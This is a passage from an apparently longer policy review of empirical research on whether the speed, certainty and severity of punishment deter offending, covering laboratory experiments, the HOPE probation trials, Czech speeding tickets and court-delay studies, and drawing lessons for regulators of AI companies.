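Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, tested whether people prefer to postpone punishment, as they should if swift punishment deters because it is more unpleasant. They gave young adults scenarios in which the type, severity and timing of the sanction varied, and the respondents strongly and consistently preferred to receive it immediately. Jaynes and Wilson attribute this to dread, since waiting for a punishment can itself be distressing. The preference was weaker for financial sanctions, as one would expect, since people benefit financially from paying a fine later.

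People can prefer an early punishment to a late one without being more deterred by the late one. A driver who already expects to lose their licence may well want to get it over with, but the wait would deter them only if they thought about those anxious months before getting into the car. A company's lawyers are more likely than a drunk driver to think that far ahead, but a company feels no dread itself, and its managers' dread matters only so far as it affects their decisions.

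### Severity against certainty at the same expected cost

Experiments that compare certainty with severity need to hold the expected fine constant. Otherwise, whichever was increased more would look more effective. In Becker's model, which one deters more then depends on attitudes to risk. Friesen (2009) explains why in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*.

Let y be a violator's income, p the probability of a fine, F its size and U(y) the value the violator places on having y. Violating is then worth

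p × U(y − F) + (1 − p) × U(y).

Raising p by 1% reduces this more than raising F by 1% only if

[U(y) − U(y − F)] ÷ F > U′(y − F).

The left-hand side is the average pain per dollar of the fine, and the right-hand side is the pain of the last dollar. For risk-averse people, each dollar lost hurts more than the one before, so the last dollar hurts more than the average and severity deters better than certainty. For people who enjoy risk, the opposite holds.

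Suppose a potential violator has an income of $20 and their utility is the square root of their income. A 20% chance of a $10 fine and a 40% chance of a $5 fine both cost $2 on average, but the first is as bad for this person as losing $2.27 for certain, and the second is as bad as losing $2.09. If complying costs $2.20, only the rare large fine deters this person.

Friesen tested the prediction on 139 students at the University of Queensland. The students first made ten choices between safer and riskier lotteries, which showed that 83% were risk-averse and 4% were risk-seeking. They then made 30 decisions about whether to pay to comply with a regulation or violate it and risk an inspection and a fine. At the end, Friesen drew one of the 30 decisions at random and paid the students according to their choices in it.

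The most informative decisions were those in which complying cost more than the expected fine, so someone who cared only about average earnings would violate. Friesen made ten comparisons in which inspections became more likely and the fine shrank to match. Compliance fell significantly in six, didn't change significantly in two and rose in two. When Friesen excluded the 49 students who had made at least one obvious mistake, only one rise remained, and it was weak. In a statistical model of the same decisions, each extra percentage point of inspection probability reduced the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. Students who made more safe lottery choices also complied more often. When the expected fine exceeded the cost of complying, the results were mixed, probably because few students enjoyed risk enough to violate.

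*Punishment in a Regulatory Setting* (Anderson and Stafford, 2003) found the same ranking in a public-goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group, so each is tempted to let the others pay. The researchers fined some of the players who let others pay. Contributions rose with the expected punishment, and the size of the fine had a larger effect than its probability. When the game was repeated, players contributed less after being punished, much like the card players who tried to recover their losses.

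*Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) reports an experiment based on antitrust enforcement, in which students responded more to larger fines and prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. The prisoners were no worse at working out what was in their financial interest, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference. A greater taste for risk among the prisoners would explain it, but Friesen notes that Block and Gerety used hypothetical choices to measure risk attitudes and found no difference between the groups.

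This may help explain why studies of crime usually find certainty more powerful, while experiments on students often find the reverse. Friesen offers a second explanation, that researchers who study crime cannot observe all offences or what offenders believe about their chances of being caught, whereas laboratory researchers set the odds themselves but leave out shame and prison. However, Nagin and Pogarsky found that certainty mattered more in a 2003 cheating experiment with students, although Friesen doubts that their increases in certainty and severity were equivalent.

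An AI company could resemble either the students or the prisoners. A large company whose shareholders own many other investments should care little about risk for its own sake, which would make certainty and severity about equally effective. An executive who would lose a job over a record fine has reason to be more cautious than the shareholders. A start-up close to bankruptcy has little to lose and so has reason to gamble, like the players who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. Developers losing the race may therefore respond most to a high chance of detection.

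A suspension order may deter differently from a fine that costs the offender the same amount. In *Hard labor in the lab*, Rizzolli and Tremewan paid people €5 to position 96 sliders on a screen, then found out how much each would pay to avoid doing it again. Participants could then steal from one another. Some of those convicted paid a fine equal to the amount they had named, and others had to repeat the task. The researchers also compared a "lenient" conviction procedure, which acquitted more of the guilty, with a "severe" one, which convicted more of the innocent.

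In Rizzolli and Tremewan's experiment, the fewest people stole when the penalty was a task rather than a fine and the procedure was severe, even though Stigler's argument implies that wrongful convictions should weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Tremewan think this combination conveyed stronger moral condemnation than a fine, which people can treat as a price. This result is mildly encouraging for interim orders, which also impose a non-monetary penalty and affect some innocent companies. However, the people who still stole took more under this combination, so the total amount stolen hardly changed. If a few AI developers can cause most of the harm, reducing the number of violators is not enough.

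### From the laboratory to a company

The sums in these experiments were tiny but large relative to what participants could earn. Payoffs in Friesen's compliance decisions ranged from A$1 to A$21, so a fine could take most of the money at stake. A fine of 3% of turnover is enormous in absolute terms but takes a much smaller share of what a company has, which leaves less room for risk aversion to affect the decision. Friesen argues that students are a reasonable stand-in for the managers many of them will become. That is fair for personal temperament, but they might not make the same choice with a board, a legal department and a competitor's launch date to consider.

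*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2012) surveyed people who make such decisions. Staff at 267 American chemical plants, 27% of those contacted, said how their plant would respond to a set of scenarios. In the first, better maintenance of the wastewater system cost $10,000 a year and reduced the chance of a $10,000 fine from 10% to 1%. The researchers then told all respondents, whatever they had chosen, that their plant had been fined, and asked again with nothing else changed. Further scenarios raised either the fine, to between $20,000 and $200,000, or its likelihood, to between 20% and 99%.

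The plants responded equally to larger fines and likelier ones, as a risk-neutral company would. But even a 99% chance of a $10,000 fine costs slightly less on average than $10,000 of maintenance. A company that cared only about money would therefore have refused the maintenance at every likelihood offered, yet likelier fines still increased compliance. Plants whose managers and staff cared more about the environment were also more likely to choose the maintenance, and some respondents may have given the answer that made their employer look best.

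Receiving the fine also made plants more likely to comply the following year, although neither the odds nor the size of the next fine had changed. The opposite happened in the card game and the public-goods game. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that a fine corrects managers' optimism about escaping punishment, which is plausible in an industry where fines are rare. None of the 267 plants had received one in the previous two years. The same could apply to AI developers while the rules are new and nobody has yet paid a fine under them.

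Earnhart and Friesen did not vary the speed of the fine, and the card game could not capture how delay may affect decisions inside a company. In the game, the person who cheated paid the penalty a few rounds later. In a company, the executive who approves an early launch may collect a bonus the same year and leave before the regulator finishes its case, so a successor has to deal with the fine. Delay could then weaken the threat far more than the company's interest rate implies, because the executive may expect never to face the penalty.

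## Randomised trials of swift-sanction programmes

HOPE, the programme that Kleiman cited in support of concentrated enforcement, was originally short for Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement. It is for people on probation, who serve a sentence in the community on conditions such as staying off drugs and meeting a probation officer. If they break a condition, a judge can revoke their probation and send them to prison. By January 2015 more than 20 American states had copied or adapted HOPE. Researchers have tested it and similar schemes in randomised trials, which assign people at random to the programme or to ordinary probation.

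### How HOPE works

When Judge Steven Alm started HOPE in Honolulu in 2004, probation officers often supervised more than 180 people each and sometimes gave a month's notice of a drug test. An officer who discovered a violation could talk to the probationer or ask the court to revoke probation, which meant writing a long report on months of infractions. Most violations went unpunished until the officer gave up and a judge imposed a long prison term.

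*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes the programme that replaced this. A judge first warns probationers in open court that every violation will lead to a short stay in jail. Each probationer is given a colour and phones a hotline every morning. Anyone whose colour is announced must take a urine test before 2 p.m. that day. Probationers are tested about six times a month at first, and less often if they keep testing clean. Officers arrest those who fail, police look for those who don't turn up, and a judge hears most cases within 72 hours. The usual sentence is a few days in jail, which people with jobs can serve at a weekend. Sentences get longer with further violations. Drug treatment is compulsory only for people who repeatedly fail.

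The speed depends on simple paperwork. An officer reports a single recent violation on a two-page form, and the hearing takes less than seven minutes on average. The court also expanded gradually, from 35 probationers to 1,500 over four years, because it could punish every violation only while violations were rare.

### The Hawaii trial and its follow-up

Hawken and Kleiman evaluated Alm's small pilot and then a randomised trial with 493 probationers at high risk of breaking their conditions, two-thirds of whom were assigned to HOPE. After a year, according to the National Institute of Justice's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012), the HOPE group were 55% less likely than the control group to be arrested for a new crime, 72% less likely to use drugs and 53% less likely to have their probation revoked. Bulman (2010) gives arrest rates of 21% for the HOPE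 group and 47% for the control group, and average sentences of 138 and 267 days respectively.

The judges at first imposed jail terms of different lengths for a first violation. Hawken and Kleiman found that longer terms did no more to prevent further violations, and the judges' sentences became more alike once they knew this. This is some evidence that severity adds little, but only the length of the first jail term varied, and the threat of prison stayed the same.

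The effects shrank with time. Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016) followed the same people for 76 months in *HOPE II*. By the end, 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the control group had faced a new charge. The HOPE group averaged 0.91 new charges per person, against 1.12 in the control group, but most of the difference came from drug charges. Rates of property and violent crime were similar. The clearest lasting difference was in returns to prison, at 13% of the HOPE group against 27% of the control group.

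The prison result is hard to interpret because HOPE changes the behaviour of judges as well as probationers. A judge who answers each violation with a few days in jail has less reason to revoke probation later. The result for new charges may understate the benefit, since 35% of the control group moved into HOPE during the follow-up, and the HOPE group spent less time in prison and so had more opportunity to commit new crimes.

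Hawken and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of recorded violations in the HOPE group led to a sanction. Probation officers put the figure at about 90%, and the 38 probationers who answered a survey thought it was close to 100%. If those 38 were typical, probationers overestimated the chance of a sanction, which added to the programme's deterrent effect.

### Replications on the mainland

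The Justice Department then paid for a larger test in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation. The HOPE group took 26,991 drug tests and the control group 4,942. At every site, at least 91% of HOPE violations led to a sanction. The courts had the most trouble with speed. Only one site held at least 60% of its hearings within three days, although more than three-quarters of violators across the sites had one within a week.

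Lattimore and colleagues found no overall advantage for HOPE in new arrests or revocations. HOPE probationers were more likely than the comparison group to go to jail (82% against 56%) and spent more days there (47 against 33). They were three times as likely to enter residential drug treatment. Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, analysed costs for the 625 people with 24 months of data. They found that the HOPE group cost the criminal justice system an average of $14,735 per person, against $11,413 for the comparison group.

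One comparison of new convictions also favoured the control group. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of programme ratings, lists an average of 0.50 new convictions per person in the HOPE group and 0.3 in the control group, a difference it describes as statistically significant. But the same entry lists no significant effect on convictions. Lattimore and colleagues report that 28% of the HOPE group and 26% of the control group had a new conviction, with a significant difference only in Arkansas. The trial gives little reason to think that HOPE either increased or reduced crime overall.

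HOPE probationers did better on some outcomes. They missed fewer appointments, paid more of their fines and fees, and failed fewer of the saliva tests that researchers gave at follow-up interviews, although only 149 people took a test at twelve months. The National Institute of Justice's *A Hopeful Approach* (2017) reports that fewer of them were arrested for property offences (15% against 20%) and drug offences (12% against 15%).

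*Decide Your Time* (O'Connell, Brent and Visher, 2016) tested a similar idea in Delaware on 400 high-risk drug users, half of them on standard probation. Probation officers ran the programme, which also used colours and a daily call. According to CrimeSolutions, participants began with random weekly tests, and a failed test or missed appointment led to four days in a violation centre, tests twice a week and Saturday treatment sessions. Another failure added a 6 p.m. curfew, and a third brought five more days in the centre. The case went to a judge only after a further failure. After 18 months, O'Connell and colleagues found no discernible difference between the groups in drug use, arrests or completion of probation.

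| Trial | People | New arrest, programme v ordinary probation | Revocation, programme v ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, one year | 493 | 21% v 47% | 7% v 15% |
| Hawaii, 76 months | 493 | 42% v 47% (new charge) | 13% v 27% (return to prison) |
| Four mainland sites | 1,504 | 40% v 44% | 25% v 22% |
| Delaware, 18 months | 400 | No significant difference | No significant difference in completing probation |

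### Programmes without random assignment

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme comes closest to constant monitoring. People arrested for or convicted of alcohol-related offences take a breath test twice a day, and a failed test typically means one day in jail. Beau Kilmer, who built the enforcement model with Kleiman, led a study comparing counties with and without the programme between 2001 and 2010, according to CrimeSolutions. Repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9% in the counties that adopted it. First-time drink-driving arrests and total traffic crashes did not change significantly.

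First-time arrests did not change, which makes the main result more credible. If something else, such as a publicity campaign, had reduced drink-driving in the counties that adopted the programme, first-time arrests should have fallen too. The lack of change also suggests that the programme deterred participants (specific deterrence) but did little to deter other drivers (general deterrence). A later study by Greg Midgette and Kilmer found that participants were less likely to return to jail.

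Washington State applied swift sanctions statewide to people under supervision. Researchers found that they reoffended less and spent less time in prison than an earlier cohort. Lattimore and colleagues caution that the state legalised marijuana during the study, which could have reduced violations by itself. Kleiman (2016) reports in *Swift–Certain–Fair* that the state also had to change its sanctions partway through to discourage people from running away.

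Tarrant County, the Texas site in the four-county trial, had already run a swift-sanction programme called SWIFT, and an evaluation without random assignment had found strong benefits. When Lattimore and colleagues tested HOPE there, HOPE probationers lasted longer before revocation, but a similar share of both groups had their probation revoked. SWIFT also used rewards, so the contrast does not prove that the earlier evaluation was wrong, but it is a reason to discount large effects from studies without random assignment.

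The benefits of a swift-sanction programme may not last after it ends. Hawken and colleagues describe an experiment in which Grommon and co-authors gave parolees six months of tests and quick sanctions, then returned them to normal supervision. The gains at six months resembled HOPE's early results, but they had disappeared by month 18.

### The dispute over the replications

Alm (2016), in *HOPE Probation*, replied that the researchers in Delaware and at the four sites had misunderstood his programme by treating it only as a system of sanctions, when it also relies on a supportive relationship between the probationer, the officer and the judge. He distinguished HOPE from the wider group of "swift, certain and fair" programmes and pointed to successes elsewhere, including Michigan's Swift and Sure Sanctions Probation Program.

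This objection is not a very persuasive explanation of the four-site trial's results. Lattimore and colleagues note that the government's call for applicants described HOPE as a system of sanctions and did not mention the counselling methods that Alm now stresses. Hawken led the team that trained the sites, and Alm joined some of the visits. Hawaii's ordinary probation officers had the same counselling training as the HOPE officers, so counselling alone cannot explain why the HOPE group did better. Sanctions might still need counselling to work, but nobody has tested that.

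Another defender, the Marron Institute at New York University, published a list of ten specific complaints. It argued that the sites had to follow a rigid formula, enforced far too many rules, jailed some people for unpaid fees, and were evaluated from the first day, before the programme had earned any credibility. These points are reasonable, and the last one matters because HOPE depends on people believing the threat. The institute also criticised jail sanctions averaging more than ten days, but Lattimore and colleagues report site averages of four to six days.

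Drug use was also disputed, because the researchers' 2016 article had not included it. Their 2018 report did, and in 2021 CrimeSolutions reviewed its rating again with the drug tests included and kept it at "no effect".

Francis Cullen and other criminologists had doubted HOPE from the beginning. In a passage that Lattimore and colleagues quote, they called it "zero-tolerance supervision" and warned against turning probation into another form of policing. They also argued that empirical support for the programme was inconsistent. Kleiman defended HOPE but agreed that the Delaware programme was largely a failure and described the results from the four sites as mixed.

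A better explanation for the different results is that the control groups were treated differently. In Hawaii, ordinary probationers rarely faced consequences for their first several violations. At the four sites, more than half of the control group went to jail at some point, and in one county officers could order short jail stays themselves. Two counties revoked the probation of only about one in ten of the control group, so HOPE had little room to reduce revocations there. The trial was a fair test of whether a typical probation department would gain from adopting HOPE, but a weaker test of whether enforcement matters, because ordinary enforcement at these sites was already stricter than Hawaii's had been.

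In at least two of the counties, the small sanctions were also backed by a weaker threat than in Hawaii, because revoking probation could lead to no more than about 90 days in prison. A few days in jail may have deterred Hawaii's probationers partly because they could face years in prison.

### Why no trial isolates speed

HOPE changed nearly everything about how a probationer experienced enforcement.

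| | Ordinary probation in Hawaii | HOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | About one a month, announced | Six a month at first, random |
| Chance that an early recorded violation leads to a sanction | About 8% | About 66% |
| Wait for a hearing | Often months | Usually within 72 hours |
| Typical sanction | Months or years in prison | A few days in jail |

A probationer who failed every test would receive about one sanction a year under ordinary probation and, at first, about four a month under HOPE. Because certainty increased so much, nobody can tell how much the shorter wait contributed. Hawken and colleagues write that little is known about the relative importance of swiftness and certainty.

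The unsuccessful trials are more informative about speed than the successful one. In Delaware and at the four sites, sanctions became both faster and more certain, yet arrests did not fall overall. Faster sanctions therefore cannot have reduced arrests much there, unless something else in the programme cancelled the benefit. The smaller sanctions might have cancelled it, because some probationers told Lattimore and colleagues that a few days in jail did not worry them.

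A trial could separate speed from certainty by giving everyone the same tests and the same jail term, and randomly scheduling the hearing after three days or after thirty. But HOPE holds people in custody until their hearing, so a later hearing would mean more time in jail and a more severe sanction. If they were released until the hearing, some could disappear, which would make the sanction less certain. The studies that come closest to isolating speed instead use chance differences in the timing of ordinary enforcement.

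### What a regulator of AI companies could copy

An AI regulator could partly copy HOPE's random drug tests by sending a public chatbot dangerous requests on unannounced days, without the company knowing which users were inspectors. The answers would arrive within minutes. HOPE runs a second laboratory test when a probationer denies using drugs, and a regulator could likewise repeat a disputed test before acting. But such tests would reveal only the failures the regulator thought to look for. They would not reveal a missing safety evaluation or the use of an unreleased model inside the company.

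Regulators can also copy HOPE's simple rules, but only for some duties. Checking whether a developer filed an evaluation report before launch is as easy as checking a urine test, but a dispute over whether its safeguards are adequate can last months. HOPE's defenders argue that a programme that punishes every violation needs a short list of rules.

HOPE also shows the value of having one authority in charge. At three of the four sites, the judge controlled the probation department or had close links with it. At the fourth, the sheriff's department ran probation, and Lattimore and colleagues found that this separation caused difficulties. The AI Office is better placed in one respect, because it can both investigate providers of general-purpose models and order them to act, without needing police or jail space.

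HOPE's seven-minute hearing would be the hardest part to copy in AI regulation. A probationer is already serving a sentence, so the judge only has to establish that a condition was broken. A company that has just released a model has no earlier finding against it and can contest the facts, the law and the size of the penalty. HOPE's procedure would fit better where a company is already under a binding order or has made binding commitments after an earlier case, since the regulator would then only have to show that the company had broken them.

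Probationers in HOPE also learn through repetition. In the Hawaii pilot, 48% of probationers missed or failed at least one test in the first year, and about a third of those never did so again. About a third of those who did so a second time stopped there. A regulator can accept this kind of learning when the violation is a late incident report, but not when it is the release of a dangerous model, because major launches are infrequent and a single one could cause serious harm.

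HOPE most consistently improved the conduct that officers checked, such as drug use and attendance. Arrests for other crimes changed much less, although the lower rate of property arrests on the mainland is a partial exception. Alcohol tests may have reduced domestic violence in South Dakota because drinking contributes to it. An AI regulator that relied on constant tests would need tests just as closely connected to the harm, or companies might learn to pass them while taking the same risks elsewhere.

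## Natural experiments on speed, certainty and severity

Unlike the HOPE trials, ordinary enforcement sometimes separates speed from certainty by chance, for example when a backlog delays one driver's ticket but not another's. This creates a natural experiment if the resulting groups differ in little except the sanction. The best natural experiment on speed took place on a few commuter roads outside Prague.

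### Speeding tickets in Říčany

*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) uses records from speed cameras that the town of Říčany began operating in 2014. The cameras measure the average speed of every passing car over several hundred metres, so the researchers could compare a car's driving before and after its owner received a ticket. They focused on drivers 14 to 23 km/h over the limit, who owe 900 Czech crowns, or about $40. The fine does not rise for repeat offenders.

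In the first year, administrative problems delayed many tickets. The town could not send tickets from a camera until the national police had approved that camera, and the approvals came weeks apart. Then a fifth camera recorded far more offences than the staff could process, and the median wait rose from 5 days to 90. Dušek and Traxler studied 14,250 tickets from this period. From October 2015 they had the town's software put each day's offences in random order. One clerk sent some of the newest tickets within four days, while the rest typically waited two to four weeks. There were another 11,250 tickets in this second period.

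In the second period, chance alone decided which drivers were notified quickly, and all of them eventually received the same kind of ticket. The table combines the researchers' baseline figures with their estimated differences. A payment counts as on time if it arrives within 15 days of delivery.

| Period | Time before the town sent the ticket | Fall in the share of rides over the limit | Fines paid on time |
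|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Up to 4 days | 12.1 points | 73.3% |
| Backlog | 5 days to 4 weeks | 10.8 points | 72.2% |
| Backlog | 4 to 8 weeks | 10.9 points | 66.9% |
| Backlog | 8 to 12 weeks | 11.0 points | 65.6% |
| Backlog | 12 to 16 weeks | 11.3 points | 65.4% |
| Random order | Up to 4 days | 8.6 points | 77.5% |
| Random order | 5 days to 2 weeks | 8.2 points | 76.5% |
| Random order | 2 to 4 weeks | 9.2 points | 76.6% |
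| Random order | 4 to 6 weeks | 8.3 points | 76.0% |

Before the ticket, these cars were over the limit on about a quarter of their rides. A ticket cut that share by 44% in the backlog period and by 34% in the second, and the effect lasted throughout the 24 weeks tracked. Delay made almost no difference. Very quick tickets look slightly more effective in the backlog period, but there were few of them and the result was sensitive to the method. In the second period, which had many more quick tickets, they had no such advantage.

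The study was large enough for its null result to be informative. In the second period, the margin of error allows for quick tickets to have cut speeding by at most about 1.6 percentage points more than tickets sent five to fourteen days after the offence. This is stronger evidence than Nagin and Pogarsky's survey of 252 students, which also found no effect of how quickly punishment came. It is also a reason not to read too much into the card game, where a few minutes' delay appeared to increase cheating.

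The result is a problem mainly for Beccaria's theory. He expected delay to weaken the lesson of a punishment, but Dušek and Traxler found no sign of this over delays of up to about 100 days. A driver who calculates would hardly care when the ticket came, because three months' interest on a $40 fine is about a dollar at 10% a year. They did not test a delay of three years, over which interest on a large fine matters, or the effect of a slow authority on drivers who have never had a ticket.

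### What drivers learn from a ticket

Late tickets reduced speeding as much as prompt ones, but drivers were less likely to pay them on time. Delays of four weeks or more reduced timely payment by 7 to 9%. Sending tickets on the first or second day may have raised timely payment by 3 to 6%, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Dušek and Traxler explain both results by what drivers learn. Drivers who have never had a ticket do not know whether anyone enforces the limit on that road. Any ticket, however late, shows them that someone does, and they slow down. Drivers must also guess whether the town will pursue an unpaid fine, which can grow to 5,000 crowns (about $220). They can learn little about that from the ticket alone, so they look for other clues, and a ticket that arrives ten weeks after the journey suggests that the office is disorganised.

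The researchers considered whether drivers were instead hoping to outlast the one-year limit on collecting fines. If so, payment should have fallen steadily as the delay grew, but it dropped after about three weeks and then stayed level. The study does not rule out that drivers had forgotten the journey or resented such a late demand. Most of the gap in payment closed once the town had chased the unpaid fines.

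The study also surveyed scholars who had published on crime in leading journals. Of the 255 who replied, 48% thought that swiftness plays a major role in deterring people who have been punished, and 24% thought it plays at least a minor one. Yet 35% of those who answered a question about the evidence knew of none, and another 22% called it scarce. The scholars' predictions of the study's results were roughly right for payment but wrong for speeding. On average, they expected a ticket sent within four days to cut speeding by 15.6 percentage points and one sent after four to eight weeks to cut it by 6.6. Experts' broad agreement that swiftness matters is therefore weak evidence that it does.

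### The benefit of an earlier ticket

A simpler advantage of an early ticket is that the driver slows down earlier. When Dušek and Traxler measured speeding from the date of the offence instead of the date of delivery, drivers with quick tickets improved first and the others caught up as their tickets arrived. After 13 weeks the groups were indistinguishable.

The cars in the backlog sample passed a camera roughly once a week. If the town ticketed 1,000 such drivers twelve weeks late, they would make about 1,300 more speeding trips past the cameras than if it had ticketed them immediately. This would be true even if a quick ticket had no stronger effect on the driver than a late one.

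The same reasoning applies with more force to a company that releases AI models. Suppose it launches a major model every four months and skips the safety evaluation until a sanction changes its practice. A sanction that comes after a month can affect the next launch, but one that comes after three years follows eight or nine more launches without an evaluation, even if it changes the company's practice just as much.

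### Delays in court

A speeding ticket notifies and punishes the driver at the same moment, but in a criminal case notice and punishment can be months apart. On 1 January 2007 Denmark merged its 82 local courts into 24 and its 54 police districts into 12. The resulting delays raised the average time between a charge and the end of the case from about six months before the reform to ten in early 2008. *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism* (Andersen 2023) followed 98,449 people charged between 2005 and 2008 for five years after each charge.

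People whose cases took longer committed fewer new offences while they waited but more afterwards. After five years, the same share of people had reoffended whether their cases had been fast or slow, but the reoffenders who had waited longer had committed more crimes. Each extra month of waiting added about 0.02 convictions per person, or about one additional conviction for every ten people who each waited five months longer.

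Andersen suggests that people with a pending case are watched more closely and have more to lose from a new offence, but that the stress of waiting does damage that shows up later. If an open case also restrains companies, the date a regulator opens an investigation may matter more than the date of the fine. In Denmark, police usually brought charges within ten days of the offence, so even cases that took a long time to resolve began quickly.

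The study compares people charged at different times, so other changes in Denmark over those years could have affected the result. Andersen found no effect for drug trafficking and benefit fraud, two offences whose cases the reform had not slowed down, which makes that explanation less likely. Andersen still calls the estimates suggestive and cautions against a strong causal reading.

Another Danish reform appears to show that quick punishment backfires. In 1994 the government introduced a "violent crime package" to send young men convicted of violence to prison immediately after sentencing. Andersen, in *First Imprisonment and the Age-Crime Curve*, examined over 500 young men and found that those first imprisoned at a younger age committed more crime afterwards. Andersen reached the same conclusion about faster processing in *Using a natural experiment to measure the impact of swifter punishment*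 (2020). However, as Dušek and Traxler point out, the reform changed several things at once. The men who went to prison sooner were younger on entry and release, and young men commit more crime. Their prison terms also covered different months of the follow-up. The result is a good reason not to hurry teenagers into prison, but it has almost no bearing on how quickly to fine a company.

Studies of whole regions test whether potential offenders respond to slow courts in general. Unusually, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and their co-authors measured certainty, severity and speed together, using data on 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. The figures below are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in crime associated with a 1% rise in each factor the year before.

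| 1% increase in | Theft | Burglary | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes detected | −0.22% | −0.15% | No clear effect |
| Average prison sentence | No clear effect | −0.19% | No clear effect |
| Days from offence to end of court case | +0.07% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The average theft case took 104 days. Cutting that by a tenth, about ten days, is associated with 0.7% fewer thefts, while raising the detection rate by a tenth, from 22% to about 24%, is associated with 2.2% fewer. Abramovaite and colleagues also ran a second model to account for the possibility that crime itself lowers detection. In that model, the effect of waiting on theft fell to 0.05% and was only marginally significant.

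The waiting-time figure is hard to interpret as a pure effect of speed. The wait is counted from the offence, so it includes the time the police took to find the offender, and a force that finds thieves quickly probably also finds more of them. Defendants who plead guilty also get through court faster. The analysis also assumes that thieves have some idea of how long local cases take, which nobody measured.

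*Court delays and crime deterrence* (Dalla Pellegrina, 2008) found that longer trials led to more property crime in Italy between 1999 and 2002. Because crime also slows courts by adding to their workload, the study used an area's distance from the main courts to isolate the effect of delay, since outlying courts tend to be less efficient. But under Italian law, as *The adverse effect of trial duration on the use of plea bargaining* explains, the court must acquit a defendant once the trial exceeds a time limit, whatever the evidence. A thief in a slow district can therefore expect both a later punishment and a better chance of escaping it. Dalla Pellegrina accepts that either the delay or the lower chance of punishment could explain the result.

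Faster procedure can also change what the police do. A Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure had weak effects on burglary and embezzlement, according to Dušek and Traxler. Denti and Di Cataldo (2026) studied a different kind of reform in *Justice Efficiency and Crime Deterrence*, but an earlier draft of their paper notes that police tend to concentrate on offences that have become easier to investigate. If so, faster procedure may reduce those crimes because more offenders get caught.

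### The chance of being caught

The evidence on certainty is much stronger than the evidence on speed, and some of the best comes from police deployments after terrorist attacks. After the bombings of July 2005, London moved many officers into the centre for six weeks. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2011) found that police activity there rose by over 30% and that crime fell compared with outer London. It estimated that 10% more policing reduces crime by 3 to 4%. In Buenos Aires, the government put a permanent police guard on Jewish and Muslim institutions after a bombing in 1994. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but did not fall one or two blocks away.

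Terrorists did not choose their targets because of local car theft, so these studies avoid the usual problem that governments send police where crime is already high. But some of the effect may have little to do with punishment. Nagin points out that police can deter crime by their presence without catching anyone.

Nagin's reviews of this research led him to narrow Beccaria's principle that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. He concludes that the more effective deterrent is "the certainty of apprehension, not the severity of the ensuing consequences". Apprehension is only the first step toward punishment, and the police studies provide evidence about that step. They do not show that raising the chance of conviction after an arrest, or of prison after a conviction, would deter people equally well.

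Other reviewers broadly agree. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Durlauf and Nagin argued in *Imprisonment and Crime: Can Both Be Reduced?* (2011) that governments could lower both crime and the number of prisoners by moving money from prisons to police. They also distrust many older studies that compare crime with the number of people in prison. These studies cannot separate deterrence from incapacitation, and because the number of prisoners depends on both the likelihood and the length of sentences, they cannot isolate the effect of either.

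More recent work by Denti and Di Cataldo suggests that later steps may matter too. In 2012 Italy closed 26 small courts and transferred their work to 23 neighbouring ones. *Equal Justice Under Law?*, an earlier draft of their paper, estimates that the ratio of cases finished to cases received rose by 10.6% in the merged courts, while property crime fell by 5.8%, organised crime fell by 7.2% and violent crime did not change. The reform did not involve the police, so the effect probably came from something after arrest. The ratio does not show whether offenders responded to a higher chance of conviction or to a shorter wait.

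Speed also increases certainty at the start of a case. *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2017) found that when police in Greater Manchester took 10% longer to reach the scene, the chance of solving the crime fell by 4.7 percentage points. Delay gives witnesses and offenders time to leave. An AI regulator would have similar reasons to act quickly, because a company may overwrite logs or change the model before anyone has copied them.

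### Longer sentences

Longer prison terms incapacitate as well as deter. To measure deterrence separately, researchers need to compare people who are not in prison but face different penalties for the same crime.

In 2006, Italy's parliament released most prisoners with less than three years left to serve. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the remaining time as well as the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different threats because one had entered prison earlier. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each extra month of threatened prison lowered the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points. This implies that a 10% longer expected sentence reduced reoffending by about 7% over the seven months studied. Abramovaite and colleagues report that a follow-up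 study also found less offending among the former prisoners' associates, which is a small piece of evidence for general deterrence.

Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies face at least 25 years in prison for a third. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were similar in age, race and time served, but those with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests afterwards. Nagin accepts the result but notes that, by the study's own estimate, the long sentences probably cost far more than preventing the crimes was worth.

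Other increases in severity had no detectable effect. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent people with a felony record who committed gun crimes to federal court, where they faced much longer terms. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at 18, when offenders move to the harsher adult courts, and found a tiny one that could easily be due to chance. In a national survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men expected a higher risk of jail once they legally became adults, but she found no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

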